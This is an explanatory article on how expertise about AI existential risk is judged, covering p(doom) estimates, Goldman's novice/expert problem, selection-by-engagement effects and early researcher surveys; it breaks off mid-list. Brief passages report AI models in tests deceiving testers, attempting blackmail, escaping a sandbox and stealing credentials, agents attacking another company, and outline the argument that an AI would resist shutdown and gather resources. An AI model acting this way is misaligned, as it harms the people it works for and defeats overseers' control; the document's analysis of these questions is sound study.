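# How expertise about AI existential risk is judged, and how opinion on it shifts

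## What is being judged, and who claims to know

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. People were already debating superhuman AI on online forums in the 1990s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), and the subject has since moved into universities, AI companies and legislatures. People who disagree about the size of the risk also disagree about which of them is qualified to estimate it. No single profession is the recognized authority, and the best-known participants in the debate include a Nobel laureate, the head of a chip company and a self-taught writer.

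In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a harm catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves room for recovery, and existential when humanity can never recover. Existential harms include extinction and a future in which people survive but have permanently lost control of their affairs, whether to machines or to a regime that nobody can remove.

### The argument for the risk

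Experts generally worry about two routes to existential catastrophe, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026): somebody turns a very powerful AI into a weapon, or people lose control of the AI itself. The dispute over expertise is mostly about loss of control, and the argument for that risk is roughly as follows. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, a system that outperforms people at practically every intellectual task. Such a system might help to build a better one (recursive self-improvement), so AI could quickly become far more capable than people. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that such a system pursues what its makers intend, which is the *alignment problem*. Training does not solve this, because it rewards behaviour that looks right to the trainer, and a system can learn to look right without having the intended goal. Whatever its goal, the system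 will usually achieve more by staying switched on, keeping that goal and gathering computers, money and energy. This tendency for very different goals to require the same intermediate steps is called *instrumental convergence*. People who try to stop the system will fail if it is much more capable than they are.

The argument does not require AIs to be malicious. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, says that AIs that wanted more computers and did not care about people would, by default, make the world unlivable for people.

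*Scalable oversight* is the search for ways people can supervise an AI on work too hard for them to check unaided, for instance by having other AI systems look for its mistakes. *Coherent extrapolated volition* is an older and more philosophical idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, proposed in 2004 that an AI should be aligned with what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Recognising these terms is one rough test of whether someone knows the literature, but the terms are not equally good tests. An engineer at an AI company is likely to meet alignment and oversight at work, while coherent extrapolated volition belongs to a strand of writing that a person could skip and still follow the argument.

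### What the numbers mean

A person's *p(doom)* is the probability they assign to a catastrophe of this kind. The phrase began as shorthand on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and AI. By September 2026 it had become a gut-level question for lawmakers and investors, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

The number means little without its time limit and its conditions. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on 9 September 2026 that he put human extinction from AI at more than 10% "within the next decade", in a post that TechSpot quoted. Yudkowsky and Soares set no date but do set a condition. Their book claims that everyone dies if a laboratory builds superhuman AI with present methods, in the summary of International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.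 Hubinger's figure looks like a small fraction of theirs, yet one person could hold both views. Leaving aside routes that do not involve superintelligence,

P(extinction by 2036) = P(superintelligence by 2036) × P(extinction by 2036, given superintelligence by 2036).

Someone who thinks superintelligence is only 12% likely by 2036, but 95% likely to be fatal if built, arrives at an overall risk of about 11%. Someone who thinks superintelligence is nearly certain by then, but 11% likely to be fatal, arrives at the same figure. The two would probably disagree about whether anyone should ever build it.

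The event being forecast matters as much as the date. NDTV reports that more than 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative also came to 10%, but for over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years if nobody introduces more safeguards. A death toll of one million would have to be about 800 times higher to meet even Grey and Segerie's threshold for a catastrophic harm. Paul Christiano, who once led safety research at OpenAI, has given different figures for different outcomes. Fortune's *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (2023) reports his estimate of 10 to 20% for an AI takeover that leaves many or most people dead. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) lists him at about 50%, which is his estimate for a broader outcome, that humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of building powerful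 AI.

The most extreme estimates remain far apart even after such allowances. In 2024, TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* reported that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, put the chance of doom below 0.01%. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, put it at 99.999999%, which leaves a one in a hundred million chance of avoiding it.

The most widely repeated estimate of AI existential risk in 2026 comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning. On 9 September he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*. He added that nobody knows how to estimate the chance, but that it would be "very foolish" to assume it was 1%. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*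 also covers the interview. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, gave a 0% chance of the world being destroyed by 2030, according to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. Reporters present the two men as opponents, and they do disagree, but someone who expected superintelligence in 2033 could accept both numbers because they cover different periods.

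Hinton has also given a figure of 10% to 20% for "the coming decades", which he calls a gut feeling. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *“AI教父”辛顿*, his time window has shrunk from 30 to 50 years, to 10 to 20, and now to perhaps 10 or less. In June 2024 he put his independent impression above 50%, but his estimate fell to 10% to 20% when he considered everything, including other people's opinions. The lower, more famous range therefore already includes a judgement about whose opinions deserve weight.

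### The groups that claim standing

AI researchers, the people who publish or work professionally in machine learning or another part of AI, know how to build these systems and where they tend to break, but many have had no reason to read about extinction. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the core safety concepts, despite their skill in machine learning. Researchers with the same honours also disagree about the risk. Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio warn of extinction, while LeCun thinks an asteroid is more likely to cause it.

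AI safety researchers work on preventing harm from AI systems, including loss of control over them. They know the arguments in detail and run the experiments that bear most directly on them. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* recounts tests at Anthropic in which models behaved deceptively, attempted blackmail in simulated settings and, in one case, broke out of a simulated sandbox and stole credentials to finish a task. Those were controlled tests, and Hubinger, a safety researcher, calls the risk from present models low, so the claim that AI could cause extinction still rests on argument. People seldom take up this work unless they already think the danger is serious, so their agreement with one another is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

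Laboratory staff overlap with both of these groups and, unlike outsiders, can see unreleased systems. Jacob Coxon spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned on 8 September 2026, saying that executives sound sensible in the press and frightened in private. Samuel Marks, a colleague of Hubinger's, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", the International Business Times reports. Nobody outside can check either claim. The staff also have a stake in what the public believes, though it is not obvious whether it favours overstating or understating the danger. Some cynics quoted by the Los Angeles Times suspect that the big companies stress the danger to attract regulation that would keep out new competitors. Hinton accuses Huang of playing the danger down to sell chips. Since there are interested parties on both sides, pointing to their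 interests does little to show which side is wrong.

Forecasters are practiced at turning vague beliefs into probabilities and revising them when news arrives. Superforecasters are chosen for their outstanding record on questions that resolve within months or a few years, not for knowledge of AI. No one has a record on questions that take decades to resolve.

Philosophers supplied much of the vocabulary. Nick Bostrom and his colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024, spent years studying how to reason about unprecedented disasters. Philosophers can test whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but they have to get their premises about what machines will be able to do from elsewhere. Economists and other social scientists know how firms and governments behave under competition, which matters a good deal if the danger comes from a race. They also depend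 on other people's estimates. Growiec and Prettner break p(doom) into four component probabilities and choose values that reproduce well-known people's guesses, taken from a list on the website of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. They call the exercise "daunting" and make no predictions, which is fair, because a model fitted to guesses cannot show which guess is right.

All of these people tend to know little about the physical means of killing everyone. Herbert Lin of Stanford, who works on nuclear risk, told CNN that "precious few AI people" know anything about nuclear weapons. In the same report, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, pointed out that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, said that an engineered virus depends on sequence,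 temperature and ordering, and that a single error makes the whole thing fail. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios of AI development, answers that a clever enough system could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. Soares thinks these details don't matter, because he has in mind an AI that can start from almost nothing and invent better weapons than anyone has now.

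If an outsider accepts Soares's assumption of a superintelligence, a virologist's knowledge of today's obstacles is little help in judging what such a system could get past. If the outsider does not, the virologist is among the few people in the conversation with relevant knowledge. The outsider therefore cannot pick the experts first and then ask them about the risk, because the choice of experts already depends on part of the answer.

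### Why the usual marks of expertise are weak

People trust surgeons and weather forecasters because their results show which of them are bad at the job. Human extinction has never happened, and as Grey and Segerie say, an existential catastrophe would leave no chance to learn from the mistake. Waiting to see who is right does not help much either. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at 10%, another puts it at 0%, and an outsider thinks they are equally likely to be right. If humanity survives those ten years, the outsider's confidence in the person who said 0% should rise only from 50% to about 53%.

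Earlier steps in the argument do produce evidence, but the two sides interpret it differently. Hinton says that critics used to dismiss the idea of runaway agents communicating among themselves as fantasy, and that all of it has since come true. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, connects this remark with the attack that OpenAI's agents made on the AI company Hugging Face in July. Huang says of Hinton that "all of his predictions have been wrong". Neither quotation identifies a prediction that the two had agreed in advance to score. The attack was serious, but it is evidence about whether agents get past their limits, which falls short of showing that they could kill everyone.

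An expert's prestige cannot substitute for a track record. Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather'* (2026) quotes Huang as saying of Hinton's warning, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific". Huang is right, and Hinton more or less concedes the point when he says nobody can calculate the risk. But that applies to Huang's estimate of zero as well. Hinton's case for caution does not need a precise number. He told the Guardian that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing.

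In some fields, a good theory makes up for missing experience. Engineers can say how a bridge of a new design will fail before anyone builds it, because they agree on the mechanics. With AI existential risk, the theory itself is in dispute. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, disputes recursive self-improvement, the step that accounts for most of the speed of AI progress in the argument for existential risk. He grants that existing programs have improved parts of their own machinery, including a coding agent that rewrites its own software and a system that finds better algorithms for training its own language model. But he denies that this is close to a self-sustaining process. He compares it with research on the chemistry of life's origin, where researchers have made many of the components of a living cell but nobody has assembled a cell from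 them.

The comparison places the burden of proof sensibly, but something nobody has yet demonstrated may still be possible. Klainerman is a mathematician and has no more of a record on this question than anyone else. According to the Financial Express, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in the same season that internal results had made him more confident that the current pace could extend into recursive self-improvement. Outsiders can check Klainerman's reasoning for flaws, but they cannot inspect Pachocki's results.

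## How an outsider could tell who is qualified

The philosopher Alvin Goldman described what he called the novice/2-expert problem, in which an outsider hears two specialists contradict each other and cannot follow the work well enough to check either. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks the outsider can sometimes have good reasons to trust one over the other without becoming a specialist. Those reasons could come from five sources: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

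Goldman defines an expert in the strong sense as someone who has many true beliefs about a subject, including its main questions, and the skill to answer new ones. An expert in the weak sense knows the evidence and what leading researchers think of it, but may be wrong about the main question. For example, a person can know every published argument about instrumental convergence and still be badly wrong about whether AI will kill anyone. Only weak expertise on AI existential risk can currently be checked.

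### Arguments

Goldman calls an expert's statement *esoteric* if an outsider cannot tell whether it is true, and *exoteric* if the outsider can. An outsider who can see that an expert's premises are true and that they support the conclusion has direct justification for believing it. Goldman thinks this is rare, because the premises that matter are usually esoteric.

The argument for AI risk looks like an exception because most of it can be stated in plain words, but it depends on a much harder question, whether training produces systems with stable goals. Anyone can see that a system will get more done if nobody switches it off. An outsider who checks simple premises like this one and finds them sound can easily think they have checked the whole argument.

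Goldman also describes an indirect way to judge experts, by watching them debate. If one expert rebuts everything the other says and the other never rebuts anything in return, an outsider may reasonably infer that the first knows more, even without being able to judge whether the rebuttals are any good. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor sign of knowledge, since coached witnesses give them too. This warning is relevant to debates about AI risk. Somebody who has argued about the subject for ten years would sound better prepared than a machine-learning professor who gets a question about it on stage, whether or not the risk was real, because the first has heard almost every objection and the professor may be hearing the standard answers for the first time.

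Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* claims that nearly everyone is almost always better off not "taking ideas seriously", because most people cannot tell a good argument from a clever bad one and would harm themselves by acting on every argument they could not refute. On this view, someone who hears the case for AI risk, finds no fault in it and carries on as before may be behaving sensibly. But they would respond the same way to a true warning, so their inaction is not evidence against the argument.

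### Agreement

Goldman objects to judging a view simply by how many people hold it, because a second opinion adds nothing if its holder would have agreed with the first person anyway. His examples are a guru with slavish followers and a rumour someone hears from four people who all got it from the same source.

He makes the point with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of some evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence should change nobody's mind. Let H be the claim that the risk is large, and let X and Y be two people who believe it. The ratio for their joint belief is

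[P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)].

If Y copies everything X believes, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y follows X only 80% of the time, regardless of the truth, because the second bracket is then 0.8 ÷ 0.8, which is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y would have been more likely to disagree with X if X had been wrong.

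Suppose an outsider gives H a 10% chance, then learns that ten people believe it. The first is twice as likely to believe H if it is true as if it is false. If the other nine are equally reliable and reached their views independently, the combined likelihood ratio is 1,024, and the outsider should end up above 99%. If the nine are reflectors, the ratio stays at 2, and the outsider should end up at 18%. If each of the nine is 85% likely to go along with the others when H is true and 75% likely when it is false, the ratio is about 6, and the outsider should end up at roughly 41%.

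John Pollock, another philosopher, suggested to Goldman that people could assume experts' judgements were independent unless they had reason to doubt it. Goldman disagreed, because people in one field so often share a teacher or an influence. Worry about AI extinction has a short history and spread largely through Yudkowsky and Bostrom, so a long list of worried people contains fewer independent judgements than names. AI researchers who dismiss the risk because a respected colleague does aren't judging independently either. Hinton's published range already allows for other people's opinions, so averaging it with their estimates counts those opinions twice.

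Agreement does count as evidence when people reach it by different routes. One person might have evidence that the other never saw, or might have checked the other's reasons for mistakes and found none. A researcher who started to worry after watching a model deceive its testers adds more evidence than one who started to worry after reading a colleague's essay.

### Credentials and kinds of competence

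Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement among experts. A university awards a doctorate when established people in the field are satisfied that the candidate has mastered the methods and facts they consider basic. A doctorate in machine learning therefore certifies that someone can do machine learning. No comparable group exists for extinction risk, which is partly why winners of the same prize can disagree about it so completely.

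Journal publications are a weak guide to who is qualified. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the field moves too fast for peer-reviewed journals, and even senior machine-learning researchers have mostly switched to preprint servers. Some safety researchers expect human-level AI soon and are reluctant to spend time writing papers. Counting journal articles therefore misses much of the relevant work, though without that count an outsider has one less way to judge expertise.

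Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists of science, classify expertise more finely than credentials do. In "The Third Wave of Science Studies" (2002) and the later book *Rethinking Expertise*, they separate *contributory expertise*, the ability to do a field's work and add to it, from *interactional expertise*, enough command of the field's language to discuss the work with those who do it. Interactional experts cannot run an experiment, but they can ask useful questions about it and recognize when an answer is wrong. Collins, who had spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists, tested himself by answering written questions alongside a real physicist. Of nine physicists who compared the answers, seven could not tell which man was the physicist, and the other two thought Collins was.

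By this measure, an AI researcher can have contributory expertise in building AI but lack even interactional expertise in the risk argument. A philosopher who can discuss the argument fluently may be unable to train a model.

Collins and Evans think that reading a field's papers is not enough to acquire interactional expertise, because a reader cannot tell which papers insiders have stopped taking seriously. This problem is especially serious in AI safety. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of 17 interviews with safety experts, was produced because many of the field's ideas "exist only in people's heads" and in lunch conversations at laboratories and shared offices. A critic who has read everything in print may still be arguing against a position that insiders dropped two years ago. Learning the unwritten ideas takes years in the company of people who mostly think the danger is serious.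 Few people who doubt the danger will do that, and those who do may change their views as a result.

In "Epistemic Trespassing" (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne describes experts who pass judgement in a field where they lack the relevant evidence or skills. Competence in one field can make them overconfident in another, because they do not know enough about it to notice what they are missing. Ballantyne is most interested in *hybridized questions*, which nobody can answer without combining several fields. Whether AI will cause human extinction is one of these. A machine-learning researcher who answers it trespasses on economics and virology, and a safety researcher trespasses on politics when predicting how governments will respond to a warning.

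Trespassers can defend themselves, in Ballantyne's account, by showing that the other field has no evidence or skills that bear on the question, or that their own skills carry over. He thinks these defences work less often than trespassers suppose, and that the usual remedy is more modesty and collaboration. The quantum-computing expert Scott Aaronson is a fairly good model, because he set aside a year to learn a field he did not know and was open about how recently he had started. Häggström (2024) recounts a talk Aaronson gave in November 2022, soon after he began a year's leave to work on safety at OpenAI. Aaronson admitted that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were roughly the same thing, when they are rival communities. His mistake is also a reason to be careful about testing experts on vocabulary, since it took a very able scientist months to correct and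 was not much evidence of how well he could judge an argument.

A physicist who lectures oncologists about cancer is trespassing on a field with many tested results. Nobody has comparable results about extinction from AI, so the charge of trespassing is much more useful against a claim about one component, such as how hard it is to engineer a virus, than against someone's overall estimate.

### Interests and track records

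Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs to show how interests can affect experts' conclusions. The conclusions were unfavourable in 38% of reports with non-profit sponsors and 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies have reason to pay for studies of the drugs they expect to do well. If there is excellent evidence of bias in one of two experts and none in the other, Goldman advises trusting the unbiased one. Such a clear difference is rare in the AI dispute, because both sides have money and reputation at stake.

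He worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because an outsider cannot detect it by asking a second member of the field. A research community might exaggerate its findings to attract funding, or have excluded the people who would have noticed a mistake. AI safety groups raise money from people who think the danger is serious, while most other AI researchers work in a field that would shrink if governments thought so too. Members of each group therefore share a reason to lean one way, which makes their agreement with each other weaker evidence.

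Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise an outsider can get. A statement that only experts can assess now may become one that anyone can check later. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. If a forecaster keeps getting such predictions right, outsiders can conclude that the forecaster knows something, without learning any astronomy themselves. They can then also trust, to some extent, the people that forecaster trained.

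Parts of the AI argument do become exoteric in this way. Ten years ago, whether AI models would try to deceive their testers was a question for specialists, but now anyone can read about cases. A prediction of human extinction could never be confirmed like this, because nobody would be left to check it. Goldman's best examples also involve questions with thousands of possible answers, such as which medicine will cure a patient, so a lucky guess is unlikely. The prediction that AI will turn out to be dangerous is too broad to earn the same credit. A sceptic commenting on *The AI people have been right a lot*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, doubted that the safety community deserved credit for making superintelligence a familiar idea, because *2001: A Space Odyssey* came out in 1968 and *Terminator* in 1984. Forecasting tournaments try to build proper track records by using questions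 that resolve sooner.

### Whether someone has engaged with the arguments

With so little else to go on, people often just ask whether somebody has engaged with the arguments, and they notice that most of those who have engaged deeply are worried. The economist Philip Trammell explained in a blog post why this pattern can arise even if the arguments are poor. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes the post at length and reuses its title.

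Trammell describes someone who encounters an unusual claim, such as that AI safety research is the best use of charitable money or that Sikhism is true. The person hears a first round of arguments. How compelling these seem depends on their true strength plus a random error, which is as likely to make them seem stronger as weaker. If they seem weak, the person leaves. If they seem strong, the person raises remaining objections and hears a second round, and so on. After a few rounds nearly everyone left believes the claim, because only people persuaded by the earlier arguments have heard the deeper ones. Trammell says that most people chosen at random and made to hear every argument would not be persuaded.

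In *selection by engagement*, people who find an argument unconvincing tend to stop reading, so those who know it best mostly accept it. Trammell thinks this is more troubling when the case is a long chain of plausible but fuzzy steps. Sceptics then stop at different steps, each rejecting one that most people accept. Believers would feel equally secure if the conclusion were false, because they could still truthfully say that most people who know the arguments agree with them, and that any given sceptic's objection looks wrong to almost everyone who has heard the reply.

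The four-step argument that opens AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* illustrates the size of the effect. Its premises are that people will build AI systems that pursue goals, that they will not work out how to give those systems goals compatible with human welfare, and that the systems will be competent enough to gain the power to achieve their goals. The conclusion is that AIs will control the future, in ways at odds with what people value. A reader can reject any of the premises, or accept all three and doubt that the conclusion follows.

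Suppose 1,000 people start reading an argument and each stops at the first step they reject. The table shows how many are still reading after each step, first for an argument where 70% of those who reach a step accept it, then for one where 40% do.

| Readers left | 70% accept each step | 40% accept each step |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After step 1 | 700 | 400 |
| After step 2 | 490 | 160 |
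| After step 3 | 343 | 64 |
| After step 4 | 240 | 26 |

In both columns, everyone who finishes the reading agrees with the conclusion. This agreement was certain in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and an outsider learns nothing from it. The share who dropped out is informative because it differs, at 76% in one case and more than 97% in the other.

How the outsider found the person who finished the argument also matters. Suppose people accept sound steps 70% of the time and unsound ones 40% of the time. If the outsider names a person in advance, hands over the argument and later learns that this person accepted all four steps, the likelihood ratio is 24% divided by 2.6%, or about 9, which is substantial evidence. If the outsider instead looks for someone who has already read to the end and asks for an opinion, the ratio is 1, even though the reading and the opinion are the same.

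Dropouts seldom leave a record. Someone who meets only a community of 240 well-read believers therefore cannot tell whether they are what remains of 1,000 people who read the stronger argument or of about 9,400 who read the weaker one.

A high dropout rate doesn't prove that an argument is bad either. Most people who start reading a difficult mathematical proof give up long before the end, and the proof may still be correct. In a similar dispute in the philosophy of religion, Rob Lovering argued that because theists have failed to convince 85% of professional philosophers that God exists, at least one of their defining beliefs must be false or meaningless. Van Woudenberg and van Eyghen (2017), in *Most Peers Don't Believe It, Hence It Is Probably False*, find multiple problems with the inference. The same field also shows what selection by engagement might look like. When David Bourget and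 David Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2009, about 72% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with about 15% of philosophers overall. Perhaps the specialists know something that their colleagues don't, but it seems at least as likely that believers are keener to spend a career on the subject.

### Which arguments exist at all

Trammell worries about which people remain, and Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, adds a worry about which arguments have been found. In "My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence" (2023), he explains why he is uneasy about very high estimates, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. He says that a small and intelligent community has spent years finding arguments for the risk, and that no community has put similar effort into finding arguments against it. If there were 50 good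 points to find on each side, and people had found 40 of those for the risk and 10 of those against, a perfectly fair reader who studied everything in print would come away with a lopsided view. Choosing readers at random would not correct this, though it would solve Trammell's problem.

Sempere also thinks that long chains of reasoning with imperfect concepts deserve less confidence than they seem to. A word such as "goal" may fit present machines badly without anyone noticing, and the error can grow with each step that relies on it. He distrusts the judgement of a close-knit community on the question that holds it together. He still thinks the risk is important, but that something has gone wrong when people treat catastrophe as all but certain.

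*In group "consensus" could just be selection effects* makes a similar complaint about effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and have funded much of the work on AI risk. It argues that they do not appreciate how qualitative the arguments are, or how dangerous that is in combination with selection. The two problems make each other worse because it may take a hostile reader to find the flaw in a loose verbal argument, while even friends can spot a wrong calculation.

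Hostile readers are the people most likely to leave early. Dutilh Novaes (2023) discusses John Stuart Mill's view that beliefs are better justified once they have survived criticism, and that teachers and learners alike "go to sleep at their post" when they have no opponent. If critics leave at step one, the remaining readers already want to go on, and they judge steps two to four leniently. The writer 1a3orn, whom Noosphere89 also quotes, argues that a movement with one really bad early step will face fewer objections to its later steps, because the bad step has driven off the people who would have raised them. 1a3orn compares this to the theory that email fraudsters deliberately tell an obviously implausible story so that only the gullible reply. Noosphere89 does not accuse anyone of fraud and thinks that honest people would produce the same pattern.

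A partial answer to Sempere's complaint is that some people have strong reasons to look for the missing counterarguments. AI companies and their investors would benefit from a convincing demonstration that the risk is negligible, and they can afford to fund one. The longer they go without producing it, the more evidence there is for the worry, but this evidence is weak because people who think a claim is silly usually don't spend time refuting it.

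### Replies to the selection argument

One reply is that people also learn from study. The readers in the table only accept steps or leave, but real readers sometimes start out doubtful, keep going and change their minds for good reasons. Whether agreement came from learning or from doubters leaving depends partly on whether people believed before they studied or only afterwards.

Individual histories suggest both selection and learning. In *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, a member of the AI safety community recalls finding a rough version of the argument "pretty compelling" at 15 and understanding little more than that until a few years before writing. Belief before understanding is the order one would expect from selection. Raemon, who commented on Noosphere89's post, describes something closer to learning. He held back for some time because he could imagine a clever argument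 convincing him of something false. He then changed his mind over about four years, partly because he read the critics' replies and found that they did not address the main points.

Noosphere89 accepts that bad criticism of an argument is some evidence for it, but thinks that selection leaves only "a very limited amount" of such evidence. If the best potential critics left at step one without writing anything, the critics Raemon read were a poor sample, which weakens his evidence. Noosphere89 also points out that in some fields a few people are far better than everyone else, so a small group with an extreme view may be right about something that others cannot yet follow. An outsider would struggle to tell such a group from one that selection has misled. To separate the effect of teaching from that of selection, somebody would have to assign the reading to people who had not chosen it and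 see how many changed their minds.

Another reply is that people who leave early may still hold objections that have good answers. Someone who stops at "we could just switch it off" has not heard the response that a capable system would anticipate this and take steps to prevent it. Their leaving is poor evidence against an argument they never reached, so an outsider should not simply count dropouts as votes against. But the people who call the answer good are mainly those who found it good enough to continue, so their confidence is subject to the same selection. The outsider has to read the objection and the answer and judge them directly, with all the difficulties that Goldman described.

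People may also leave for reasons other than the objection they give. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, suggests that they engage with many arguments at different rates and get fed up with the whole subject, rather than rejecting a particular step. He thinks this makes little difference to Trammell's conclusion, but it matters to anyone hoping to win sceptics back, because refuting their stated objection would not address the real reason they left. An outsider can also make the selection worse by listening only to people who have shown that they can reason carefully about strange futures. That standard excludes anyone who correctly decided, after brief thought, that the subject was not worth their time.

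The most effective reply is that the case for AI existential risk consists of several arguments, not a single chain of steps. AI Impacts lists ten, and if they are independent, a reader who rejects one still has reason to read the others. The well-read would then include people who accept only some of the arguments and a few who reject them all. Agreement among them would be some evidence for the conclusion, because they could have disagreed. There are signs of such variety among safety researchers, since Christiano and Yudkowsky hold very different views of how AI could go wrong and neither has left the field.

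How far the reply succeeds depends on whether the routes are independent. If most of them assume that AI will become far more capable than people, a reader who doubts this rejects most of the list at once, and the selection works much as before. Having many arguments also gives a reader more chances to be persuaded by mistake. If ten bad arguments each convince 5% of readers independently, about 40% of those who read all ten will accept at least one. In *Against Doom and Pause AI*, segyges writes that an essay by 1a3orn makes a good case that having many arguments isn't a merit in itself. He therefore tries to collect objections to doom that barely overlap, each of which would considerably strengthen the case for doom if somebody proved it wrong. An outsider could test a list of reasons to worry in the same way, by asking how many of them could fail without others failing too, and how much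 less worried their supporters would be if one did.

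## Surveys of AI researchers: who is counted and what they answer

A survey can reach some of the people who are missed when experts are selected for their engagement with AI risk. A pollster who writes to everyone who published at a machine-learning conference last year will invite researchers who rejected the argument for AI risk at its first step, and others who have never read it. But the pollster still has to choose whom to invite and how to word the question, and most people who are invited don't respond.

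### Two early polls

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups the same questions, and reported the answers in "Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence" (2016). They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

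| Group | Invited | Replied | Average chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 18% |
| Participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 8% |
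| Everyone | 549 | 170 | 18% |

The people in Oxford had come to discuss artificial general intelligence, meaning machines with the full range of human intellectual abilities, and they rated the worst outcome three times as likely as the most-cited authors did. They were also much more likely to reply, making up 20% of the people invited but 42% of those who answered, so the overall figure of 18% leans towards their view. Weighting the four groups by the number invited lowers it to about 12%. The survey's figure for what AI experts thought in 2013 could be anywhere from 6% to 24%, depending on who counts as an expert.

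Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought that Müller and Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In 2016 he polled the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), who hold one of the field's main honours. He asked them when superintelligence, as Bostrom defined it, would arrive, and 80 of the 193 fellows replied. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni combined the last two groups and concluded that 92.5% of respondents considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. He published the result in MIT Technology Review under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

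Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, replied in the same magazine that November. They objected that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, but his headline was about whether it would be dangerous. Russell, an AAAI fellow, had answered "more than 25 years", although he is one of the best-known people worried about extinction. Bostrom, too, thought the experts in his survey gave too little weight to late arrival dates. Dafoe and Russell added that more than half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents saw at least a 15% chance that the effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad.

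Etzioni's poll is fair evidence that eminent AI researchers did not expect superintelligence soon, but it provides no evidence about how dangerous they thought it would be. Geoffrey Hinton was among the fellows who let Etzioni name them as respondents.

### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked researchers directly about the danger in four rounds of its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), held in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the first two rounds it invited people who had published at either of two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. For 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The questions hardly changed between these rounds, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

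The surveys invite people based on their publications, so the organisers cannot pick them for their opinions. But this rule includes a doctoral student with one accepted paper and excludes a senior engineer whose employer keeps its results secret. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years. Grace and colleagues warn that respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and caution against treating their predictions as a reliable guide to the truth.

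Respondents divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The worst is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts also gave each respondent one of three more direct questions, chosen at random:

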